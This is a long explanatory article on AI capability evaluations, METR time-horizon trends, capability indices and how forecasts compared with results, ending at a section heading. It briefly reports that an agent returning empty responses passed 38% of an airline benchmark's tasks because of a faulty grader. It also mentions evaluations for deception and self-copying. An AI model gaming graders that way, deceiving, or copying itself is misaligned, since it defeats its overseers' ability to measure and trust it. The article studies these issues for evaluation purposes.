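# Have AI evaluation results surprised forecasters and broken from trend lines?

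## What is compared: evaluations, trend lines and forecasts

An AI evaluation is a structured test that scores what an AI model can do. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and government institutes, nonprofits and universities run their own tests. Scores on many of these tests have climbed quickly, and people predict them in two ways. An analyst can fit a curve to past results and extend it, which gives a trend line, or a person or panel can state in advance what score they expect, which gives a forecast. Whether a result was a surprise is a separate question from whether progress has sped up, although commentators tend to claim both at once. Forecasters can be surprised by a result that falls exactly on the trend line, or can correctly expect one that lands far above it.

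### The tests and who runs them

Most of the evaluations that people forecast are meant to measure capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical definition of capability, under which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A test records performance, which is whether the system actually succeeds during the test. Performance falls short of capability when testers give a model poor tools, unclear prompts or too little computing time. Evaluators therefore work to get a model's best performance, a process called elicitation.

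A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators give to every model. They hold conditions constant, according to *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), so that differences in score can come only from the systems themselves. Older benchmarks mostly posed multiple-choice questions. In an agentic benchmark, the model uses tools over many steps, for example to fix a software bug, and a grader checks the final outcome. This check can be unreliable. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines a test of airline customer service that includes impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the tasks and beat an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so anyone who forecast scores on that test was partly forecasting a fault in the grader.

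Dangerous-capability evaluations test for skills that could cause serious harm. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) list cyber offence, deception, weapons acquisition and the ability to copy oneself onto other computers, among others. They distinguish these evaluations from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use such skills harmfully. They expect developers' own staff, outside researchers with access to the model, and independent auditors to run the tests. They also want developers to test weaker models before a large training run and forecast the finished model's scores, so that a dangerous result does not surprise them.

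Governments now test AI systems too. The UK AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems, meaning those among the most capable of their time. Its methods range from automatically graded question sets to simulated computer networks and "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps a human user. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles roughly every eight months. The institute cautions against treating the report as a forecast, and a trend line through past results becomes one only when someone extends it into the future.

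### Time horizons and capability indices

Many trend lines track the time horizon, a measure that the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times, and it uses estimates for the rest. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the model usually finishes them several times faster.

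The other common scale is a capability index, which gives each model one score estimated from many benchmarks. This helps because single benchmarks saturate, meaning that top scores get so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates strong models. The research group Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks and estimates each one's difficulty from the results of models tested on several of them. Epoch AI chose the units arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. New data can shift a model's ECI slightly even when nobody has retested that model, so anyone making a prediction in ECI points should state which version of the index they used.

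### Who makes the forecasts

Many of the forecasts come from survey panels. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast AI results for the end of 2025. It recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter, and Epoch AI reports that half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast reflects the views of people who follow AI closely, which may differ from those of the public or the average economist.

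The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruits differently for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts from over 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, and also includes 60 superforecasters, people selected for a record of accurate forecasts on general questions. According to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, some of the 60 finished in the top two percent of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The others hold a certificate from the company Good Judgment, and neither qualification requires knowledge of AI.

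Prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold let anyone enter a forecast or a bet and revise it later. The crowd is self-selected, but the running record shows what it believed on any given day. Finally, individual analysts publish forecasts with their reasoning. One person is a small sample, but an analyst who names the trend line and explains a departure from it gives readers the reasoning that a panel median usually leaves out.

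### Three comparisons

Ajeya Cotra, an analyst who now works at METR, did this. In January 2026, the longest measured 50% time horizon was about five hours. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster than the trend. In February, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

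Cotra's forecast differed from a simple extrapolation of the trend line by about a quarter of a doubling, a comparison that was possible before any result existed. Comparing the result with the forecast shows whether an informed person was wrong, while comparing it with the trend line shows whether the pace of progress has changed. Both predictions soon looked too low, because the estimated result reached half of Cotra's figure with ten months left. That estimate was imprecise, though, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

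On a logarithmic scale, the gap between forecast and result is the gap between forecast and trend line plus the gap between trend line and result. Suppose a trend line predicts 4 hours, a panel's median forecast is 2 hours, and the result is 8 hours. The panel missed by two doublings, one because it forecast below the line and one because the result beat the line. A reader who saw only the panel's miss would think progress was two doublings above the trend line instead of one.

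A result can land near only the forecast, only the trend line, both, or neither. In the invented cases below, the trend line always predicts 4 hours.

| | Result near the line | Result far from the line |
|---|---|---|
| Result near the forecast | Both right: forecast 4 hours, result 4.5 | Only the line wrong: forecast 14 hours, result 16 |
| Result far from the forecast | Only people wrong: forecast 1 hour, result 4 | Both wrong: forecast 4 hours, result 16 |

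If a result fits the trend line but surprises forecasters, the problem is mostly in how they made their forecasts. They may have started from an outdated score or ignored the trend. If forecasters correctly predict a result that breaks from the trend line, they probably knew something that past scores did not reflect, such as a new training method. A result that both surprises forecasters and breaks from the trend line is the most likely to be a real jump in capability, but a faulty or altered test would produce the same pattern.

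### How to measure a surprise

"Far" in that table can be measured in several ways. The most direct is the percentile at which the result falls in the forecast distribution. Cotra's 20th percentile was around 15 hours and the 80th around 40, so Cotra gave less than one chance in five to a year-end figure of 50 hours or more.

The spread of a panel's central guesses is easy to confuse with the uncertainty that each person reports. The AI Digest survey let people add 80% intervals to their forecasts. Epoch AI found that 87% of the intervals for SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, contained the result, compared with 70% for Cybench, a cyber security benchmark. Because everyone forecast the same two results, these shares show how widely each result surprised the panel, but it would take many questions to tell whether any one person's intervals are the right width.

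For quantities that grow by doubling, such as the time horizon, the natural measure is the gap in doublings:

gap = log₂(actual / predicted)

The gap multiplied by the doubling time (the calendar time in which the quantity doubles) gives the months ahead of trend, which is how much later the line would have reached the observed result. If the line predicts 4 hours, the result is 8 hours and the doubling time is 6 months, the gap is log₂(8/4) = 1 doubling, so the result is six months ahead. A result of 3 hours would give a gap of log₂(3/4) = −0.42 doublings, which is about two and a half months behind.

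A gap of one doubling between a result and the trend line may be measurement error. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put the usual error at a factor of about two, or one doubling, in each direction. By that estimate, the 8-hour result has an interval from 4 to 16 hours, and the line's prediction is at the edge of it. The error is larger for stronger models. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, or 1.4 doublings down and 2.1 up. A single model slightly above the line is therefore very weak evidence of a trend break, much weaker than a run of models above it.

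Some of this error cancels when a result is compared with a trend line. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in human completion times included. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If all the horizons shift together, the line shifts with them and the gap between the result and the line remains. A forecast stated in hours doesn't shift, so a change of method before the result arrives can alter the gap between the forecast and the result.

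Equal gaps in doublings need not be equally hard to cross. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, which would undercut any talk of a "big leap". This is a serious objection to claims about how much better a model has become, but less so to the percentile, which depends only on the order of the numbers.

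Percentage scores need different treatment, because they cannot pass 100. The usual remedy is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rise in success rate from 50% to 80% is about the same size in log-odds as a rise from 80% to 94%, although the first is 30 percentage points and the second is 14, because each multiplies the odds of success by about four. The odds are 1 to 1 at 50%, 4 to 1 at 80% and nearly 16 to 1 at 94%, which correspond to log-odds of 0, 1.39 and 2.75.

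Log-odds suit the way benchmark scores change with capability. Epoch AI fits each benchmark with a logistic curve, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − b))), where p is the model's score as a fraction, C its capability, b the benchmark's difficulty and a its steepness. This is equivalent to ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(C − b), a straight line in C. Equal steps in log-odds on one benchmark therefore represent equal steps in capability as the index measures it. This does not hold between benchmarks, because a differs. Near the ceiling, small changes in score also produce large changes in log-odds. On a test of a hundred questions, going from 98 to 99 correct adds 0.70, about as much as going from 50 to 67, and could result from one badly written question.

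### What a fair case needs

These measures help only if the prediction and the result are about the same thing. The forecast must also be dated before the result was published. The model's release date matters too, because a forecaster may have used the model for some time before the result is published. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time horizon evaluation and sometimes publishes well after it starts.

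The forecast also needs a named baseline, the score from which it starts. Several weeks after the AI Digest survey opened, its organisers updated the reference scores to include OpenAI's o3 model. The SWE-bench Verified score rose from 55% to 71.7%, and the score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, rose from 2% to 24%. The pooled median therefore combines early and late forecasts made from different baselines.

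A comparison also needs to specify which trend line it uses. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Starting from a 4-hour horizon, the historical rate gives 13 hours after a year and the 2025 rate gives 26, so a result of 20 hours would beat the first line and fall short of the second. The choice of line also changes how doublings convert into calendar time, since one doubling takes about seven months at the historical rate and four and a half at the 2025 rate.

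Last, the result must come from the same test under the same rules. The 24% starting score on FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own testing, while Epoch AI, whose evaluations settled the question, measured at most 18.7% for the same model. The computer-use benchmark OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecasting period, and a tenth of its tasks rely on live web data. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing a benchmark's set-up at release for this reason. The rules also include the software around a model. On the original SWE-bench, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best outside tooling raised average success by almost 40% in late 2024.

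METR's own scale has changed in this way. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. A January forecast in hours on the old tasks cannot be compared with results on the new ones without an argument that the two scales agree.

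A question's wording can matter as much as the test. LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2027. The superforecaster Dan Mayland told FRI that he answered 2%, mainly because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution. Even a correct proof published in 2026 would therefore come too late to count.

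## How a trend line becomes a predicted score

An analyst draws a trend line by choosing past results, a variable to plot them against and a curve to fit through the points. Most analysts plot results against each model's release date, though some use the computing power used to train it. Reasonable analysts choose differently, and their predictions can differ several-fold.

### A straight line on a log scale

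The trend in METR's time horizon is the simplest example. Analysts usually keep only the models that beat every earlier model when they came out, because they want to know how capable the best AI will be. They take the logarithm of each model's time horizon and fit a straight line by least squares:

log₂(h) = a + t / T

Here h is the time horizon, t is the release date, T is the doubling time and a is the level at the starting date. Over each doubling time, log₂(h) rises by one and h doubles. If the line is at 1 hour and T is six months, it predicts 4 hours after one year and 16 hours after two years.

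Nguyen and Fithian note that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth comes from the data rather than the statistical method.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis, found that a straight line, a quadratic curve that keeps steepening, a power law and a curve that levels off all fit the same points about equally well. In September 2028, the straight line reaches tasks that would take a person a month. The quadratic reaches them ten months earlier. For tasks that would take a person 125 years, the gap grows to more than two and a half years, and the curve that levels off almost never reaches them. A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 would probably count against some of the shapes, but adding the older AI models barely changed how well each curve fit.

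### The fitting window

The choice of which past models to include can affect a one-year forecast even more than the shape of the curve does. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons on a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and gave doubling times for several periods. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of about 5 hours. The table projects that horizon 402 days forward, to the end of 2026, using each of METR's doubling times.

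| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 21 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 42 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 114 hours |

In rounder figures, a 7-month doubling time gives about 18 hours and a 4-month one about 48.

The long window includes more models, which makes the slope more stable, but it averages over years in which developers trained their models quite differently. The short window is closer to current practice but has fewer data points. Even with a fixed window, the predicted score varies widely. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives a predicted time horizon of 28 to 68 hours at the end of 2026.

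The predictions also depend on the starting point, which in the table is the newest model rather than the fitted line. If that model were half a doubling above the line, every prediction in the last column would be about 40% too high.

Changing the tasks can also change the slope, even without a new model. On METR's older tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the line became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that capping task length at 8 hours would lower 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

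### Curves for scores with a ceiling

If a benchmark score rises from 20% to 50% in a year, a straight line predicts 80% a year later and an impossible 110% the year after that. Analysts therefore fit an S-shaped curve, which is a straight line in log-odds. The log-odds rise from −1.39 to 0 in the first year, so the curve predicts log-odds of 1.39 and then 2.77, which correspond to scores of 80% and 94%.

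The analyst has to choose the curve's floor and ceiling. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores about 25%, and mistakes in the questions can hold even a perfect model below 100%. For RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research that isn't scored in percentages, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) set the ceiling at 1.67, the average of the best scores that the test's designers thought achievable.

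An S-curve is particularly hard to fit when all the scores are still low, because the data do not yet show where the steep part begins. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, suspect that their method overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

### Prediction from training compute

An analyst can use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, instead of the date. Benchmark performance tends to rise steadily with the logarithm of this number. Developers often complicate the comparison by training a small model on more data than is efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run. Pimpale and colleagues correct for this by replacing the model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training error.

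A larger problem is that developers keep finding better algorithms, so the same compute buys more capability each year. Ho and colleagues separate the two effects with this equation:

C = k · ln(F) + b

C is a model's score on their capability index, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart. F is its training compute, k measures how much compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Ten times as much compute therefore adds about 0.39 units. Better algorithms add about 0.3 units a year at the frontier, so the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. That figure is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from no reduction to fiftyfold depending on the Llama family.

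A forecast based on compute therefore requires a forecast of algorithmic progress too, unless it covers only one family of models. It also requires figures that the developers of most frontier models no longer publish, so Pimpale and colleagues did not use compute for their final predictions.

### From release date to Elo rating to benchmark

Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods. Two predict a benchmark score directly, from either release date or compute. The other four first predict a measure of general capability and then convert it into a benchmark score.

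One such measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. As in chess, a model's rating depends on which opponents it beats. The alternative, called PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. Earlier work found that PC-1 accounts for about 80% of the variation in scores.

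To use Elo, the team first finds the models that had the highest rating when they came out and fits a straight line to their ratings by release date. It then fits an S-curve of benchmark score against Elo, using every model with a score because the relationship should be the same for weak and strong models. To make a prediction, it extends the line to the chosen date and uses the S-curve to convert the resulting Elo rating into a benchmark score. Using Elo helps because almost every well-known model has an Elo rating, while few have a score on any particular agentic benchmark.

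The team tested the six methods on 38 models and six non-agentic benchmarks. It sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next group's scores. It then added that group's actual scores to the data to predict the third group, and did the same for the fourth. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models, in percentage points.

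| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

PC-1 predicted scores most accurately, but the team chose to predict from release date using Elo, which was slightly less accurate, because Elo ratings were easier to get. The backtest only weakly supports a forecast a year ahead, because some of its test periods lasted only two months and every period had few frontier models.

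For the actual forecasts, the team ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with a simple agent that had two command shells and a file editor. The "low-elicitation" forecast used these scores, and the "high-elicitation" forecast also used the best published scores, which came from agents with more elaborate tools and prompts. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple agent and 62.2% with the best public one. For RE-Bench, the team had only the scores METR got from eight models with little elicitation.

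| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | Expected date of strong performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0, the expert level, in December 2026 |

The SWE-bench Verified forecast for the frontier was close. In the scores collected for *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026), the best model at the start of 2026 was Claude Opus 4.5 with 80.9%, about six points below the forecast. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April, a month after the forecast date for reaching 90%. The 95% interval for that date ran from October 2025 to September 2027, so the central estimate was much more accurate than the stated uncertainty suggested. The 54% forecast applies only to the team's simple agent, so it can't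 be tested against developers' own scores.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because most of their data came from before "reasoning" models, which spend extra computing time working through a problem before they answer. OpenAI introduced these models with o1 in 2024. The forecasts may instead have been too high because the published scores reflected better agents as well as better models, and the curve therefore extended a run of improvements in tools that was already slowing.

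The two Cybench forecasts are close together because few people had yet tried to get the best performance out of models on that test. The 66% figure reflects that limited effort, and it could easily be too low if developers started to take the benchmark seriously.

The RE-Bench forecast is harder to check because METR has included RE-Bench tasks in its time-horizon suite. Each RE-Bench task should take an expert about 8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, which suggests expert-level performance came well before December. But the horizon is based on how often a model passes, not on the quality of its solution, which is what RE-Bench measures. The forecast's 95% interval also ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any result would have fit.

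### Building a capability index

A capability index rates models as the Elo rating does, but it uses test results instead of people's preferences. Its statistics come from item response theory, which examiners use to estimate both each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. In an AI index, models take the place of students, and whole benchmarks usually take the place of questions.

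This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 50% on benchmark X, model B scores 50% on benchmark Y, and model C scores 80% on X and 20% on Y. If both benchmarks have a steepness of 1, model C's capability is 1.39 units above the difficulty of X and 1.39 below that of Y, so Y is 2.77 units harder than X. A score of 50% means a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so model B is 2.77 units more capable than model A.

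Ho and colleagues do this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores. They leave out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because those results give little information about how the benchmarks compare. They then adjust every capability, difficulty and steepness until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty that discourages extreme values. Shifting or stretching the whole scale would fit the scores equally well, so they fix the scale by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1.

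The fit uses neither release dates nor compute. The resulting frontier scores still rose in a nearly straight line over time, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which is only roughly true. Claude models tend to score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. The index also depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

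### From the index to a time horizon

An index score means little to most people, so Ho and colleagues convert it into a time horizon. They took the models that also had METR results, picked about 60% of them at random and fitted a straight line between the index and the logarithm of the horizon. The result, in minutes, is:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-5 has an index score of 2.65, which gives exp(5.20), or about 181 minutes. The table compares the formula's results with METR's estimates on its old and new tasks. The formula may have been fit to some of these models, so the table illustrates the formula but does not test it.

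| Model | Index score | Formula | METR, old tasks | METR, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 min | 5 min | 4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 56 min | 60 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 min | 86 min | 101 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 94 min | 121 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 138 min | 214 min |

For Claude Opus 4, the formula gives half of METR's figure or less. This fits the finding that Claude models are better at software than you would expect from their overall score, since METR's tasks are mostly software tasks. A forecaster who used the formula for a new Claude model would probably guess too low.

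On the 40% of models not used to fit the formula, its predictions had an R² of 0.85. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that. R² was usually lower on individual benchmarks, with a median of 0.62 across the 18 with enough data. It was 0.75 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and negative on SWE-bench Verified, even though that is a software benchmark. It was 0.97 on FrontierMath, but with data from only about ten models, so that could easily be luck.

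The 0.85 also came from one random split of a small group of models. Donahue repeated the exercise with 19 models and 1,000 random splits and got a median R² of 0.91, although the data were newer and the index used developers' own scores.

The formula can be imprecise for a single model even when R² is high. Because the index is in an exponent, an error of 0.1 units changes the predicted horizon by about 45%. The ten best models in the study were all within about 0.2 units of each other, which corresponds to a factor of two in time horizon. The prediction also depends on which models are included in the fit. When Donahue used this approach to predict the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a straight line fitted to all 19 models gave 16 hours and a quadratic gave 27. When fitted to only the 14 newest models, both gave about 16 hours.

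The formula also converts the trend in the index into a doubling time for the horizon. A rise of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, so the horizon doubles every four months. The paper's main text rounds this to about five months. Both figures are closer to METR's doubling time since 2023 than to its doubling time since 2019.

### Whether progress has accelerated

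If progress has sped up, a line through the whole history will be too shallow. Ho and colleagues tested this by extending the index's trend line using only data from before September 2024. They chose that date because it was just before reasoning models arrived, which made it the hardest test for the trend line. The line slightly underestimated progress over the following year, and every model that set a new record after the cutoff was a reasoning model.

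They also used a computer to search for the date at which two straight lines fit the index better than one. The search put the break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration. In simulations, the method usually detected a real doubling within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none, so a positive result is only a reason to investigate further.

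Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) has a better test. It compares curves by how well they predict results that they have not yet seen, which is also what a forecaster needs. It covers four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems

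Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, one used separate lines for reasoning and other models, one allowed a single break at a date selected by computer, and the other five steepened over time in different ways. Epoch AI fitted every curve to the early results and measured the error on later ones, then added one result and repeated this. Its main score was the average error over the following six months. It also checked whether removing any one result would change which curve scored best.

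For the first three measures, the single straight line did clearly worse than the alternatives. Separate lines did best overall, with a jump in performance when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not say exactly how fast progress had become or whether it was still speeding up, and forecasts differ greatly depending on the answers.

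A single straight line did best on WeirdML V2. Models get only five attempts at each problem on this benchmark and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained them for these conditions. But the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in the trend.

The three positive results are also not fully independent, because the general index and the mathematics index share some benchmarks, including FrontierMath. All three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can use the result to train models. There is strong evidence of an acceleration in these fields, but much less for work that is harder to check.

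The pace may have changed again since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. If the estimate is right, a line fitted only to the first year of reasoning models is already too shallow.

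### The case for an S-curve in the time horizon

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the data might instead show progress starting to slow. METR's straight line had an R² of 0.98, but they pointed out that METR had compared it with few alternatives. They took 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted an S-curve to the horizon itself:

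h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁t + δ₂)))

Here γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it rises. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, halfway up, and slows after that. METR had said this point would be far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

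This comparison favours the S-curve. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a factor-of-two error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues measure errors in the horizon itself, so the result depends almost entirely on the newest few models, and a model with a 5-minute horizon has almost no effect. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that their curve has more parameters and that they tested it on the same data they fitted. They said they aimed to show that a plateau was plausible, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible too.

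METR says it doesn't fit such a curve because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. The S-curve from February illustrates the problem. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's estimates for the record-setting models before and after this curve's inflection point were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, so the ceiling was between three and four hours.

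The 15 models did not include Claude Opus 4.5, although METR had published its horizon of nearly 5 hours in December 2025. The interval around that estimate included the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with a horizon of about 12 hours. Even the bottom of its 95% interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling, so the simple S-curve had failed within weeks.

The paper's second model is harder to dismiss. It treats an AI model's horizon as the product of its basic capability and its reasoning ability, each of which follows its own S-curve. When one levels off, the other can keep the product growing, so a series of separate technologies can look like one exponential. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows quickly at first, then more slowly, and flattens after the last inflection point. In their fit, basic capability passed its inflection point in November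 2024, and reasoning would do so in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off.

The results since July do not show a plateau. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update found continued exponential growth in some capabilities. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months and that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's update uses new tasks, and models did worse on work that requires judgement, but a plateau should still have slowed growth on tasks that a computer can check.

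Ge and colleagues could reply that their model predicts a plateau only if there are no further breakthroughs. That condition is reasonable as economics or history, but it makes the model very hard to test, because anyone can attribute continued growth to a new breakthrough. The general argument that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve is hard to test too. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that nothing can grow forever, but a forecaster needs to know when growth will slow, and the general argument doesn't include a date. The multiplicative model did include one, and growth has so far continued past it.

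## Mathematics, knowledge and competitive programming: forecasts and results

### History: the 2021 contest

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks. They gave a probability distribution for each June from 2022 to 2025, and each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH has problems from contests for strong American high-school students, without answer options. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on subjects from high school to postgraduate level. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first forecasts with the results.

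| Benchmark | Best score in August 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |

Both results fell in the far tail of the forecasts. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. But scores on a test of image recognition under deliberate attack rose more slowly than they expected.

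The set-up explains some of the miss, because Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter. The forecaster Eli Lifland thought a wider one might have covered the MMLU result, but very probably not the MATH result. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a forecast without this limit. The actual MATH score of 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026, four years later. Timing also contributed to the miss, because Google released Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day the forecasts came due.

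A log-odds trend line would have done worse than the forecasters. The best MATH score was about 7% when the dataset appeared in January 2021, and it had not improved by August. GPT-3 scored 44% on MMLU in September 2020, and nobody had beaten that a year later. Both trend lines were flat, so extending them would have meant forecasting no progress. A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The same rise in log-odds would have taken MATH from 6.9% to 47%. The reader picked this example after seeing the MATH result, so the close match to it is partly luck, but the example would have been a good reason to forecast a much wider range.

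By the following summer, forecasters could extrapolate from the earlier rise in scores. Another rise of the same size in log-odds would have put MATH at 93% and MMLU at 85% in June 2023. The actual results were 69.6% and 86.4%. The extrapolation was almost exactly right on MMLU but far too high on MATH, where a single model had produced nearly all of the earlier rise. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, did better overall by also estimating the gains from specific improvements, such as larger models. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th.

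### History: the 2022 tournament

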